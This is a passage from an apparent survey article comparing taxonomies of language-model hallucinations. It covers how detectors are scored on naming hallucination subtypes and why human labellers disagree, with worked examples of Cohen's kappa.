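| Invented | The sentence depends on something that doesn't exist | Messi's famous "airplane kick" |
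| Subjective | An opinion about something real | Messi is the best player in the world |
| Unverifiable | A factual claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts | Messi sings to his family in his free time |

Even these examples don't all fit their definitions. Deleting "never" would make the sentence about the captaincy true, so it could just as well be a relation error.

*HAD* has the broadest of the four lists. It sorts 11 types into five groups, each of which falls under either faithfulness or factuality.

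| Top level | Group | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Instruction | Task type inconsistency | Does a different task from the one requested |
| | | Task requirement inconsistency | Breaks a requirement such as length or format |
| | Input | Contradiction with input content | Conflicts with the supplied text |
| | | Baseless information | Adds something unsupported when the task requires keeping to the input |
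| | | Information omission | Leaves out something a complete answer needs |
| | Internal | Contradiction within output content | Contradicts itself or reasons badly |
| | | Structural incoherence | Is repetitive, disjointed or incomplete |
| Factuality | Contradiction | Factual recall error | Gets a single basic fact wrong |
| | | Factual inference error | Confuses or misinterprets several facts |
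| | Fabrication | Fabricated entity | Invents a person, object or concept |
| | | Fictional attribution | Invents a claim about something real |

Some of these subtypes would not count as hallucinations in other studies. One is structural incoherence, illustrated by a recipe that lists the same quarter-cup of milk twice. The name "factual recall error" implies a cause that readers can't determine from the text alone. Simhi and colleagues found that a model can encode a fact and still get it wrong.

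### The same sentence on different lists

The passage about the library says that fire closed it in 1931 and that the city reopened it two years later. Suppose a model writes:

> The library stayed closed for five years because the city could not afford a new roof.

The figure is wrong and the reason is invented. The table below shows which labels fit each part. It includes a more detailed list from *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a set of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers. The list divides five broad types into 22 narrow ones.

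| List | "Five years" | The reason |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues (RAGTruth) | Evident conflict | Evident or subtle baseless information |
| Ji and colleagues (ANAH) | Contradictory, for the whole sentence | No separate label |
| Mishra and colleagues (FAVA) | Entity | Unverifiable |
| *HAD* | Contradiction with input content | Baseless information |
| Bekhouche and colleagues | Numeric error or date error | Unsupported claim, causal error or fabricated explanation |

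Several of these labels are debatable. On the RAGTruth list, the label for the reason depends on whether the labeller sees it as an invention or a natural assumption. On the FAVA list, "entity" doesn't strictly fit the figure, because changing "five" to "two" would not make the whole sentence true. If the model had answered without the passage, the HAD labels would probably be factual recall error and fictional attribution.

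Labels don't translate simply from one list to another. Belikova and Rykov match the labels of several lists and describe the correspondences as many-to-many. For example, RAGTruth's "conflict" covers FAVA's entity, relation and contradictory errors, and its "baseless information" covers both invented and unverifiable ones.

Even that mapping can fail on individual examples. One answer in the ANAH set credits Omar Khayyam with a book called "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". The reference says his surviving works "include" three others, one of them about dividing a quadrant of a circle. Ji and colleagues label the sentence contradictory and replace the title with that of the quadrant work. But "include" doesn't rule out a fourth book, so "unverifiable" would also be reasonable. If no such book exists, the FAVA label would be "invented". Merging these test sets by matching label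 names will therefore create some wrong reference labels.

### Errors that fit more than one subtype

Subtypes are mutually exclusive only if the list sorts errors by a single criterion and each labelled piece of text contains a single error, and usually neither condition is met.

A wrong duration, such as "five years", is both a wrong number and a wrong time. In a real case from Bekhouche and colleagues, a model was asked which chapter of the Qur'an has two places for prostration. It named the right chapter but gave the verses as 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77. The reference label is "numeric error", which belongs to the broad type "factual contradiction". But the list also includes "citation mismatch", which covers linking a claim to the wrong verse and belongs to "context inconsistency". Both labels fit, so even the broad type is open to dispute.

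Sometimes the label depends on how a reader would correct the error. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a source in which 100 people fell ill, 95 of them passengers and 5 of them crew. The model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". This can be corrected by changing 100 to 95, which treats the error as a wrong number, or by changing the phrase to "100 people, including 5 crew", which treats it as a wrong category.

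A sentence can also contain two separate faults. Suppose a model writes, "The Carrow Report blamed the boiler, so the library fire must have started at night." If the report doesn't exist, the sentence contains an invented entity. It also contains an invalid inference, because the conclusion wouldn't follow even if the report were real. Correcting either fault would leave the other in place, and a single label would leave one of them unrecorded.

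One error can also lead to another. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that carry out industrial maintenance tasks in several steps. In one case, a user asked whether the water flow in a cooling unit had shown any anomalies. The anomaly detection tool returned nothing, but the agent writing the summary reported that anomalies had been found. The paper labels this both procedural, because the agent claimed to have completed a step that gave no result, and factual, because it reported a finding that didn't exist. The paper calls its five types "mutually clarifying" and let labellers choose several. Of the 154 agent runs with a labelled type, 75 had more than one, although these could come from different steps of the same run.

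Ji and colleagues present statistical evidence that errors build on each other. In English answers, 58.5% of sentences were hallucinated when an earlier sentence was, compared with 14.6% when none was. But these figures appear to combine two groups of answers. GPT-3.5 wrote half of the answers with access to the reference text, and about 9% of its sentences were hallucinated. An early version of InternLM-7B wrote the other half without the text, and 57% of its sentences were hallucinated. An early error is therefore a strong sign that the answer came from InternLM-7B. Even if errors within an answer were independent, the second sentence of an answer in this mixture would be hallucinated roughly 50% of the time when the first was, and 24% of the time when it wasn't. Much of the gap may therefore come from combining the two groups rather than from one error causing the next.

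The HAD test set is designed to keep the types of hallucination from overlapping. GPT-4o inserted one error into one span of each text, and the rules for each type exclude similar types. For example, a factual recall error must concern a single fact, and baseless information must not conflict with the input. Only 66% of the raw examples met the rules, and the labellers edited many of the others to fit. The paper acknowledges that real outputs often contain several errors or overlapping ones, so a good score on this set doesn't show that a detector could label the errors in ordinary text.

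### How the labelling scheme affects the score

If each item can have only one label, labellers need a rule for choosing when several fit. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, labels each problem by the earliest mechanism that caused it. *HINTBench* (2026), another agent test, has labellers go through the possible faults in a fixed order and stop at the first match. The rule for TRIVIA+ was to keep the most severe label. These rules can give different labels to the same output, and a detector that isn't given the rule can lose points for naming an error that is present.

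When an item can have several labels, measured agreement depends on how much credit a partial match gets. Badave and colleagues compared a model's labels with a human reviewer's on 141 runs in which both had found a hallucination. The labels were identical in 58.2% of runs. The average overlap, which is the number of types both chose divided by the number either chose, was 0.746.

Another option is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each type. Mishra and colleagues do this for every sentence, then average the F1 scores of the six types. Their published formula for the precision of type $t$ is

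$$\text{Prec}^t = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[e_i^t = e_i^{*t}]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[e_i^t = \text{TRUE}]}$$

where $e_i^t$ is the detector's answer for sentence $i$ and $e_i^{*t}$ is the reference label. This can't be what they calculated, because the numerator also counts sentences where both answers are "no". A detector that correctly flagged one sentence out of ten and passed the other nine would have a precision of 10. The numerator should count only the sentences where both answers are "yes".

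Asking about each type separately also changes what a false alarm means. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), a text that counts as negative for one type may still contain an error of another type. If a model detects that error and answers "yes" to the question about the first type, the answer counts as a false alarm, even though the text is hallucinated.

A detector can be scored at each level of a hierarchical list. If it confuses factual recall with factual inference on the HAD list, it is wrong at the lowest level but right at the two above. But higher levels are easier to guess. For the 1,124 hallucinated examples in the HAD test set, always choosing the most common label would be right 17.5% of the time with 11 types, 33.1% with five groups and 76.8% with two categories. A detector's better score at a higher level means little unless it rises by more than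 this baseline.

### What a detector needs to see

Some subtypes are visible in the text alone, but most are not.

| What the detector needs | Subtypes it can then identify |
|---|---|
| Only the text | Self-contradiction, incoherence, opinion stated as fact |
| The source | Conflict, baseless information, omission |
| Facts about the world | Entity and relation errors, invented entities |
| The earlier steps of an agent's work | References to results that don't exist |
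| The task's rules and each agent's role | Skipped steps, actions outside an agent's role |
| Repeated answers from the model that wrote the text | Missing knowledge, or knowledge the model failed to use |

Omission is unusual because the answer contains no wrong words to mark. The HAD labellers mark the missing words in the input instead, and RAGTruth has no label for omissions.

An invented entity is hard to confirm because the detector has to establish that something doesn't exist. Mishra and colleagues distinguish invented entities from unverifiable claims, which the evidence neither supports nor refutes. Their labellers had to list the ten web pages they had checked before calling a claim unverifiable. A detector with no search tool can't make this check and may have to guess between the two labels.

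Badave and colleagues order their five types by the evidence required to identify them. Identifying a factual error requires only the step itself and the true data, while identifying an error of scope, in which an agent does something outside its role, requires a description of that role. But their prompt for the model judge has no field for the agents' roles. It also departs from their formal definition by defining an error of scope as answering another question or changing the target of the task.

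### What subtypes are for

Knowing the subtype can help an editor choose a repair. On the FAVA list, the editor replaces the wrong words in an entity or relation error and deletes the other four types. Ji and colleagues replaced the title of Khayyam's supposed book but deleted an unverifiable claim that he had helped develop the decimal system. There is less evidence that naming the type leads to better repairs. In a human evaluation of the HAD detector, 96 of 110 corrections were acceptable, but the sample included only errors whose type the detector had named correctly, so the evaluation can't show whether corrections are worse when the type is wrong.

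Subtypes can also point to a cause. Badave and colleagues associate factual errors in an agent system with poor use of evidence, procedural errors with faulty control of the steps, and scope errors with poor coordination. For single models, Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers, and 19 ranked the difference between lacking a fact and misapplying it as the most important dimension of hallucination. Researchers often ignore this difference in practice. Of the 91 papers Kim and colleagues reviewed, 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those had never tested whether a different prompt or setting would remove the error.

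A third use of subtypes is to weigh harm. *CuraView* (2026), a system for checking medical records, groups its seven error types by clinical risk. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed 59 hallucinations, of which 42.4% were wrong numerical thresholds and 10.2% were fabricated attributions, which the paper calls the most dangerous type. Micro-F1 and macro-F1 don't reflect that danger unless someone adds weights for it.

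The main objection to detailed lists of subtypes is that many of their distinctions don't affect any decision. A company that blocks every answer containing an error doesn't need to know the error's type. FAVA's six types lead to only two kinds of repair, and Niu and colleagues' own detection prompts don't use their distinction between evident and subtle hallucinations. Mishra and colleagues argue that types also differ in how much checking they require, since one reference may be enough to identify a wrong name, while identifying an invented entity requires searching several sources. This is a good reason to distinguish types before checking an answer, but a much weaker reason to do so after the check is done.

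Subtype scores usually count all confusions between labels as equally bad, even though only some lead an editor to make the wrong change. An editor would delete a sentence about an invented entity even if the detector labeled the entity unverifiable. But if the detector labels a wrong birth date as invented, the editor deletes a sentence that needed only a new date.

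## How well models identify the subtype

Prompted language models identify the type of hallucination better than a trivial guess, but they are still often wrong. GPT-5.2 (2025) chose the correct type out of nine for 31% of erroneous sentences from peer reviews. An unnamed model both detected the error and named its type in 56% of hallucinated answers about company filings. Scores like these combine several kinds of failure. The model may miss the hallucination, have no label for it, have two labels that both fit, or lack the evidence to tell the types apart.

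### Four tests of naming

In the company-filings study of November 2026, Chen and colleagues had a model try to write nine hallucinated answers to each of 454 questions, one for each type of hallucination. A separate check confirmed that 3,654 of the 4,085 usable answers, or 89%, were hallucinated. The other 431 were failed attempts, so they may differ from ordinary correct answers. Chen and colleagues don't name the model they used as a detector.

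Badave and colleagues studied errors that nobody had planted. Their data set, Trajel (May 2026), contains 225 runs in which AI agents worked on industrial questions. Human reviewers found a hallucination in 153 of the 224 fully labeled runs (68%). A model judge, also unnamed, read the question, the expected answer, the agent's reasoning and its final response, and could assign each run any of five hallucination types.

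Lin and colleagues (September 2026) had Qwen3-32B insert errors into sentences from real reviews of machine-learning papers. About a third of the sentences in their detection test are hallucinated. In the naming test, every sentence is hallucinated, and the model being tested picks one of nine types after being shown evidence from the reviewed paper.

The test set in *HAD* has 2,248 outputs from tasks such as summarising, storytelling and mathematics. Half of the outputs contain an inserted error. The detector receives the task's input but no outside references, and labels each output with one of 11 hallucination types or "no hallucination".

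| Test and detector | Detection | Trivial score | Naming | Trivial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings, first prompt | accuracy 0.80 | 0.89 | accuracy 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Company filings, two-stage prompt | accuracy 0.96 | 0.89 | accuracy 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Agent runs, model judge | F1 0.855 | 0.812 | micro-F1 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Peer-review sentences, GPT-5.2 | F1 0.71 | 0.51 | micro-F1 0.31 | 0.11 |
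| *HAD* test, GPT-4o (2024) | accuracy 0.63 | 0.50 | accuracy 0.40 | 0.50 |

The trivial baseline for detection is to flag everything. For naming the type, it is to give the most common type for every filing, answer "procedural and factual" for every agent run, guess at random on the peer reviews, and answer "no hallucination" every time on the *HAD* test.

Chen and colleagues report accuracy, but F1 scores can also be calculated from their counts. The two-stage detector assigned 3,509 subtype labels, of which 2,048 were right, so its micro-F1 is 2 × 2,048/(3,509 + 3,654), or 0.57. Its macro-F1 over the nine types is 0.51, including a zero for one type it never assigned. For the agent runs, macro-F1 is 0.54, well below the micro-F1 of 0.69, because the judge did badly on two rare types.

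Badave and colleagues conclude that detecting a hallucination is easier than classifying it, but their results are more mixed when agreement is corrected for chance. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the human reviewers was 0.46 on whether a run contained a hallucination at all, but 0.66 on scope errors, 0.61 on procedural errors and 0.60 on factual errors. It was much lower on logical errors (0.21) and referential errors (0.18), which are references to things that never appeared in the run. The judge's detection errors were mostly false alarms. It caught 141 of the 153 hallucinated runs but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones.

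Badave and colleagues describe the 0.46 as inter-annotator agreement, but one of the two annotators is the model judge, so it doesn't measure how much two people would agree. It may also be slightly too high, because the reviewers' files included the judge's verdict, with an instruction to ignore it at first.

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can detect hallucinations in Korean financial dialogue, but not whether they can name the subtype, so it doesn't provide a fifth comparison. Half of its 808 samples contain hallucinations created by injecting errors, and the detector sees the retrieved passages. On the yes-or-no task, Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 of 0.76, against 0.67 for flagging everything. The finer task has four classes: sound answers, justified refusals, unjustified refusals, and a single class for contradictions, unverifiable claims, irrelevant answers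 and answers to unanswerable questions. A model can therefore do badly on it by misjudging refusals, even if it could tell a contradiction from an unverifiable claim.

### Naming errors that start as detection errors

A detector can't identify the subtype of a hallucination it misses, so most subtype scores partly measure detection. In the company-filings study, the first prompt missed 5% of regulatory hallucinations, such as invented legal requirements, but 38% of reasoning errors. Across all nine types, the published rates imply that it missed about 800 hallucinations, or 22% of the total. It named the correct subtype for 45% of all hallucinations, so it must have caught the remaining third but misnamed them. It therefore named about 57% of the hallucinations it caught correctly.

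The detector's 80% accuracy on the yes-or-no question is below the 89% for always answering yes, but it was far from useless. If the miss rates are right, it raised only about a dozen false alarms on the 431 clean answers, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.88. (Another table in the paper has it catching every temporal error, while the miss rate for that type is 11%, so these estimates are approximate.)

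Chen and colleagues also looked for patterns in the missed answers. The miss rate stayed between 19% and 24% regardless of the length of the filing excerpt or the question. Surprisingly, answers that departed further from the correct one, or from the filing, were generally harder to catch. Perhaps a small edit, such as a changed figure, contradicts the filing directly, while a long rewrite mostly adds claims that the filing doesn't mention.

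In the agent runs, about two-fifths of the judge's 151 mistakes over types came from disagreeing with the reviewer about whether there was any hallucination. The other 89 came from the 141 runs that both had flagged, where the judge left out 64 types that the reviewer had chosen and added 25 that the reviewer hadn't. It mainly erred by choosing too few types, averaging 1.4 per run to the reviewers' 1.6. Judge and reviewer chose exactly the same set in 82 of these runs, but micro-F1 across all 141 is 0.79 because most of the mismatched sets overlapped.

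GPT-4o showed some ability to recognise hallucination types on the *HAD* test, although its overall accuracy was 40%, below the 50% it would have got by always answering "no hallucination". Its published accuracies imply that it named the correct type for roughly half of the hallucinated texts, whereas always choosing the most common type would have been right for 17.5% of them. They also imply that it passed only roughly a third of the clean texts, so most of its errors were false alarms.

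Lin and colleagues used only hallucinated text, so models had to name the type of error without first deciding whether there was one. Prompted models still did poorly. With the same nine types to choose from, GPT-5.2's micro-F1 fell from 0.31 when it was given a single sentence to 0.17 when it was given a whole review. Much of that drop probably comes from having to find the error before naming it. When GPT-5.2 had to mark the erroneous words in a review, its F1 was 0.58 if any overlap counted as correct and 0.46 if the boundaries had to match exactly.

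### Labels that the detector never used

With the first prompt, the detector in the company-filings study almost never used two of the nine labels. It never used "instruction drift" and used "reasoning hallucination" only twice, both times wrongly. Chen and colleagues suspect that the prompt didn't list these labels as options, and they recommend checking this before trying other improvements. The two types make up 849 of the 3,654 hallucinations, so without these labels the detector could have named at most 77% of them correctly, even if it had caught every one. The two types also account for about half of the hallucinations that it caught but misnamed.

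The two-stage prompt listed both labels, and the detector now named 45% of the reasoning hallucinations correctly. But listing the label was not enough for instruction drift. The detector named only 9% of those cases correctly and used the "instruction drift" label just 41 times in the whole test, although 396 examples called for it.

The new prompt still left out a ninth type, "default PHANTOM", which has 301 examples of hallucinations written in the style of the original PHANTOM benchmark. Because the label describes where an example came from rather than what is wrong with it, a detector would struggle to recognise this type even if the prompt listed it.

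The prompt in *HAD* defines all 11 types and includes two worked examples, so missing labels can't explain the prompted models' scores on its test. GPT-4o still misnamed or missed about half of the hallucinations. It had inserted those errors itself, working from definitions of the same types, although people later edited many of them.

### Types that overlap

The two-stage detector's results by type suggest that some labels are much harder to tell apart than others.

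| Type in the company-filings study | Examples | Times the detector used the label | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | 452 | 474 | 446 | 0.96 |
| Entity | 357 | 307 | 278 | 0.84 |
| Temporal | 441 | 432 | 340 | 0.78 |
| Numerical | 400 | 610 | 345 | 0.68 |
| Unsupported inference | 454 | 1,072 | 336 | 0.44 |
| Reasoning hallucination | 453 | 484 | 205 | 0.44 |
| Reasoning errors | 400 | 89 | 64 | 0.26 |
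| Instruction drift | 396 | 41 | 34 | 0.16 |
| Default PHANTOM | 301 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four types are defined by what the false content is about: a rule, a name, a time or a number. Their combined micro-F1 is 0.81, compared with 0.35 for the other five.

Three of those five types have nearly interchangeable names. An answer that draws a conclusion the filing doesn't justify could be an unsupported inference, a reasoning hallucination or a reasoning error. The first detector labelled 66% of the reasoning hallucinations as unsupported inferences, and merging those two types alone would raise its subtype accuracy from 45% to about 53%. It is unclear how much of that gain reflects overlap between the types and how much reflects a missing label, because the first detector may not have had "reasoning hallucination" as an option. The second detector did have that option and still classified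 fewer than half of the reasoning hallucinations correctly.

The reference label in this study records what the generating model was told to write. If the model was told to drift from the question and did so by giving a wrong figure, the reference label is "instruction drift", even though a reader sees a wrong number. The first detector labelled 24% of the instruction-drift examples as numerical errors and 19% as temporal ones. The numerical label may describe the visible error, though Chen and colleagues find it surprising.

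Computer code presents the same difficulty. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, sorted hallucinations in 3,120 samples of generated code. They note that one often can't tell from the finished program whether the model forgot a requirement or reasoned badly from it, so they count only direct conflicts with the task as hallucinations. For example, setting the second number of a sequence to 1 when the task gives it as 3 is a hallucination, while trying to use a number before calculating it is a reasoning error. A detector without this rule would have little basis for treating the two bugs differently.

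Lin and colleagues' list has a similar problem with dates. Its "number" type covers any number, including years, and its "temporal" type covers time references, so a wrong year fits both. The detailed guidelines put a wrong year under "number". Prompted models had F1 scores of 0.55 to 0.73 on number errors and 0.14 to 0.31 on temporal ones. They did worst on hyperbole, with scores of 0.04 to 0.15. An exaggerated claim can also be an overgeneralisation or an unsupported conclusion, which are separate types on the list.

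Overlap between types is a plausible cause of many of these errors, but the evidence is indirect. In a direct test, people would mark every label that fits each example, and a model's answer would count as correct if it matched any of them. Of the four studies, only Badave and colleagues' allows more than one label per example. It has the highest micro-F1, but also the fewest types.

### More options and rare types

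A detector that guesses scores lower when it has more types to choose from, but comparing each score with its trivial baseline accounts for this. A longer list might also make a model reason worse, but none of the four studies tested this by giving the same model a short and a long list for the same texts.

Rarity is a weak explanation for the results on company filings. The nine types have similar numbers of examples (301 to 454), but F1 still ranges from 0 to 0.96.

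In the agent runs, the judge scored lowest on the two rarest types, with an F1 of 0.26 on logical errors (21 cases) and 0.22 on referential errors (17 cases). Rarity lowers precision because even a few false alarms can outnumber the correct detections. The judge wrongly applied the referential label to only 3% of the runs without a referential error, but that made 7 of the 10 referential labels wrong. It wrongly applied the procedural label to 20% of the runs without a procedural error, yet its precision on that type was still 75%.

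Recall doesn't depend on how common a type is, however, and the judge's recall was far lower on the rare types. It found 3 of the 17 referential errors and 4 of the 21 logical ones, compared with 78 of the 95 procedural ones. The referential and logical errors must have been harder for it to detect or to distinguish from other types.

### Missing evidence

Badave and colleagues suggest that the judge missed logical and referential errors because finding them requires comparing several steps of a run. That is reasonable, but the results don't fit their own ordering of the types, in which scope errors should need the most context. The judge agreed with humans most on scope errors, and their explanation of the agreement scores describes these errors as needing only local evidence. The looser definition in the judge's prompt may account for the mismatch, because it is easy to check whether an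 agent answered a different question from the user's.

The prompt also changes the definition of the referential type, from referring to something absent from the earlier steps to referring to something that doesn't exist. If an agent cites a reading from a real sensor that it never consulted, the formal definition covers the error, but the prompt's arguably doesn't. The prompt also has no separate field for what the tools returned. Different definitions and missing evidence could both have lowered the score, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

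*HAD* provides a better test of the effect of evidence because its main detector judged the same examples with and without five retrieved Wikipedia passages. The detector, HAD-14B, is a 14-billion-parameter model trained for the task.

| Type | Examples | F1 without passages | F1 with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall error | 66 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Factual inference error | 54 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
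| Fabricated entity | 74 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Fictional attribution | 67 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Retrieved passages helped with three of the four types but barely helped with the recall of single facts, where one might expect a reference work to be most useful. The search may often have failed to return the passage with the right fact. Without the passages, HAD-14B often labelled recall and inference errors as "no hallucination", so some of the gain may come from detecting more errors rather than from better identifying their type.

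Sometimes a model can't tell the type of hallucination from the answer alone. To create answers to unanswerable questions, Cho and colleagues took a correct answer and replaced its supporting passages with similar ones that lacked the necessary facts. The wording of the answer didn't change, so it is a hallucination only because the new passages don't support it.

Better evidence did not help Qwen3-32B detect hallucinations in Lin and colleagues' test. The model judged review sentences using the full paper, passages from a keyword search, or passages meant to be the ideal evidence. With worked examples in the prompt, its Matthews correlation was 0.59, 0.61 and 0.60, respectively, so lack of access to the right passage did not limit detection. Lin and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison for naming the subtype.

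### What training changes

Models improved most at naming the subtype when they were trained on labelled examples. The table compares prompted and trained models on Lin and colleagues' reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS conference. The first three columns of scores are for single sentences.

| Model | Detection (Matthews correlation) | Type, micro-F1 | Type, macro-F1 | Type from whole review, micro-F1 |
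|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 (2025) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
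| Random guessing | 0 | 0.11 | about 0.11 | 0.11 |

Among the prompted models, Mistral-Small-3.1 was the best at naming the subtype but second-worst at detection, where GPT-5.2 was the best. As in Ren and colleagues' real chats, a model that detects errors well doesn't necessarily name their subtype well.

In the table, Qwen3-32B's micro-F1 for naming the type rises from 0.30 before training to 0.84 after, and its F1 on hyperbole rises from 0.05 to 0.87. The nine types were the same both times, so neither the length of the list nor sentences too ambiguous to classify can explain most of the original failures. The model must have learned something in training about how this data set uses its labels.

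That could reflect a real skill or just familiarity with this data set's labeling conventions. Lin and colleagues tested the trained Qwen3-32B on errors that two other models had inserted. When Mistral-Small-3.1 inserted the errors, micro-F1 fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, so the detector wasn't relying on one model's writing habits. But every inserting model followed the same detailed instructions for each type. A detector could learn, for instance, that wrong years are labeled "number" in this data set, which wouldn't help it with another list of types.

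*HAD* reports a similar jump. HAD-14B, trained on about 90,000 examples, was right on 83% of the test set when it had to choose among the 11 types and "no hallucination", compared with 40% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and 30% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o inserted the errors in both the training and the test examples, and the tests on other data sets covered only detection. (The detailed results for HAD-14B average to a macro-F1 of 0.67, while the main results give 0.76, so the two may come from different runs.)

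Neither study shows how well a trained model identifies the type of naturally occurring errors. Lin and colleagues tested whether detectors could find the 20 hallucinations that their experts had found in 1,161 real reviews. The trained Qwen3-32B found all 20 but also flagged 252 reviews that had no hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 (2026), with only a prompt, found 17 and wrongly flagged about three reviews. When errors are rare, a current prompted model can therefore be far more useful than the trained one, even though the trained model beats every prompted model in the table. Opus 4.7 has no published score for identifying the type.

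### Deciding on presence before type

Chen and colleagues' two-stage detector is a single rewritten prompt that tells the model to decide whether there is a hallucination before identifying its type. With this prompt, detection accuracy rose from 80% to 96%, and subtype accuracy rose from 45% to 56%.

The new detector was better at telling hallucinations from clean answers, and didn't just flag more of both. The published counts imply that it missed between 4% and 5% of the hallucinations and passed more than 90% of the clean answers. It also did much better on the types that the first prompt had handled worst.

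The two-stage prompt hardly improved subtype identification among detected hallucinations. The subtype was correct for about 57% of the hallucinations detected with the first prompt and 58% to 59% of those detected with the two-stage prompt. About ten of the eleven points gained in subtype accuracy therefore came from detecting more hallucinations, assuming that both scores are percentages of all 3,654 hallucinations, as Chen and colleagues define the measure. The additional hallucinations detected with the two-stage prompt may have been harder to classify, which could hide a small improvement.

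The order of the two steps may not have caused any of this. The new prompt also changed the list of labels and the decision rules, and told the model to compare each answer with the correct one. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the first prompt included the correct answer. If it didn't, adding it could alone explain the better detection, since a correct answer helped so much in Kumar and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues also designed the new prompt after studying the first detector's mistakes, then tested it on the same examples. They recommend confirming the improvement on held-out data.

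To isolate the effect of asking about presence before type, a researcher would give one model the same evidence, labels and definitions under two prompts, one asking for both together and the other asking for presence first, and score both on new examples. The closest comparison in these studies is between two versions of HAD-14B trained on the same texts, one to name the type and the other only to say whether there was a hallucination. The version that names types was slightly better at detection on the *HAD* test set (89.1% against 87.8%) and better on HaluEval's responses to general requests (79.9% against 76.6%), but worse on HaluEval's question-answering part (86.7% against 92.4%). Having to name the type doesn't consistently make a trained detector better or worse at detecting hallucinations.

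## Why human labellers disagree

Two people who read the same response may disagree about whether it contains a hallucination, or agree that it does but disagree about the type. Researchers who build test sets therefore often have two or more people label some of the same examples, and report how well the labels match.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two labellers read the same 100 responses and each marks 40 as hallucinated. They both mark the same 34 and both pass the same 54, so they agree on 88%. If each had marked 40% at random, they would both mark a response 16% of the time and both pass it 36% of the time, so they would agree on 52% by chance.

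Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the labellers achieved. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.75$$

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a hallucination test for models that process audio, defines both kappa and the plain agreement rate, and notes that the plain rate does not correct for chance.

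The labellers then name the type of each of the 34 hallucinations they both marked, and agree on 22 (65%). If there are three types and each labeller uses them for 50%, 30% and 20% of the hallucinations, they would agree by chance on 38% (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), so kappa for the type is about 0.43.

That figure depends on which responses it covers. If "no hallucination" counts as a fourth type and all 100 responses are included, the labellers agree on 76 of them (54 + 22), and kappa rises to about 0.59. The labellers are no better at naming types, but the score now also counts the responses that both judged free of hallucination.

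Kappa also depends on how common hallucinations are. If each labeller had marked only 10 of the 100 responses and they still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa only 0.33.

Cohen's kappa compares two labellers. For three or more, researchers often use Fleiss's kappa, which has the same form, but $p_o$ is the share of labeller pairs that agree, averaged over the examples. If two labellers answer yes and a third answers no, one of the three pairs agrees, so that example contributes 1/3 to the average.

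### Presence and type in the same study

The fairest way to compare agreement on whether a hallucination is present with agreement on its type is to have the same people label the same texts. Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026) made this comparison in *HIVE* while checking the labels for a new detector. Two people independently labelled 120 short answers to factual questions, using a list of accepted answers. They decided whether each answer was correct and, if not, chose one of six types, such as factual error, fabrication or incomplete answer.

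The labellers agreed on whether a hallucination was present for 94.2% of the answers (kappa 0.883) and on its type for 83.3% (kappa 0.799). They disagreed nearly three times as often about type, but they also had more ways to disagree about it. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is much less likely when two people choose a type than when they answer yes or no. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 50% for presence and 17% for type. As a result, the gap is almost 11 percentage points in plain agreement but only 0.08 in kappa.

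The type figures may cover only the incorrect answers, though Zhao and colleagues don't say so. About half of the 120 answers were correct and had no error to name, so if the figures covered all 120, chance agreement on the label "none" alone would be about 25%, which is higher than the 17%. The automatic judge that had produced the detector's training labels matched the final human labels on whether there was an error for 92.5% of answers, and on the type of error for 78.3%.

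Two studies from earlier sections also report both kinds of agreement.

| Study | Presence | Type | Number of types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (*HIVE*) | kappa 0.88 | kappa 0.80 | 6 |
| Bekhouche and colleagues, broad types | kappa 0.92 | kappa 0.86 | 5 |
| Bekhouche and colleagues, narrow types | kappa 0.92 | kappa 0.80 | 22 |
| Mishra and colleagues (FAVA) | 75.1% | 60.3% | 6 |

Bekhouche and colleagues' agreement figures are probably higher than they would have been if two people had labelled the answers separately. An expert labelled each Arabic answer, and a second person then reviewed the expert's record. A reviewer who can see a plausible label may accept it, even if they would have chosen a different one. The drop in agreement from broad to narrow types is still informative, because the same people reviewed both. They had the most trouble with similar types, such as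 unsupported claims, citation mismatches and overly specific additions.

Mishra and colleagues describe their figures as Cohen's kappa but report them as percentages of agreement. If they are raw percentages, correcting for chance agreement could narrow the 15-point gap, as it does in *HIVE*.

In a larger study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) hired five people for each of five languages to mark hallucinated words in long answers and classify them by the six FAVA types, with a Wikipedia page as the reference. Here too, kappa was higher in every language for whether a word was hallucinated than for which type of hallucination it was.

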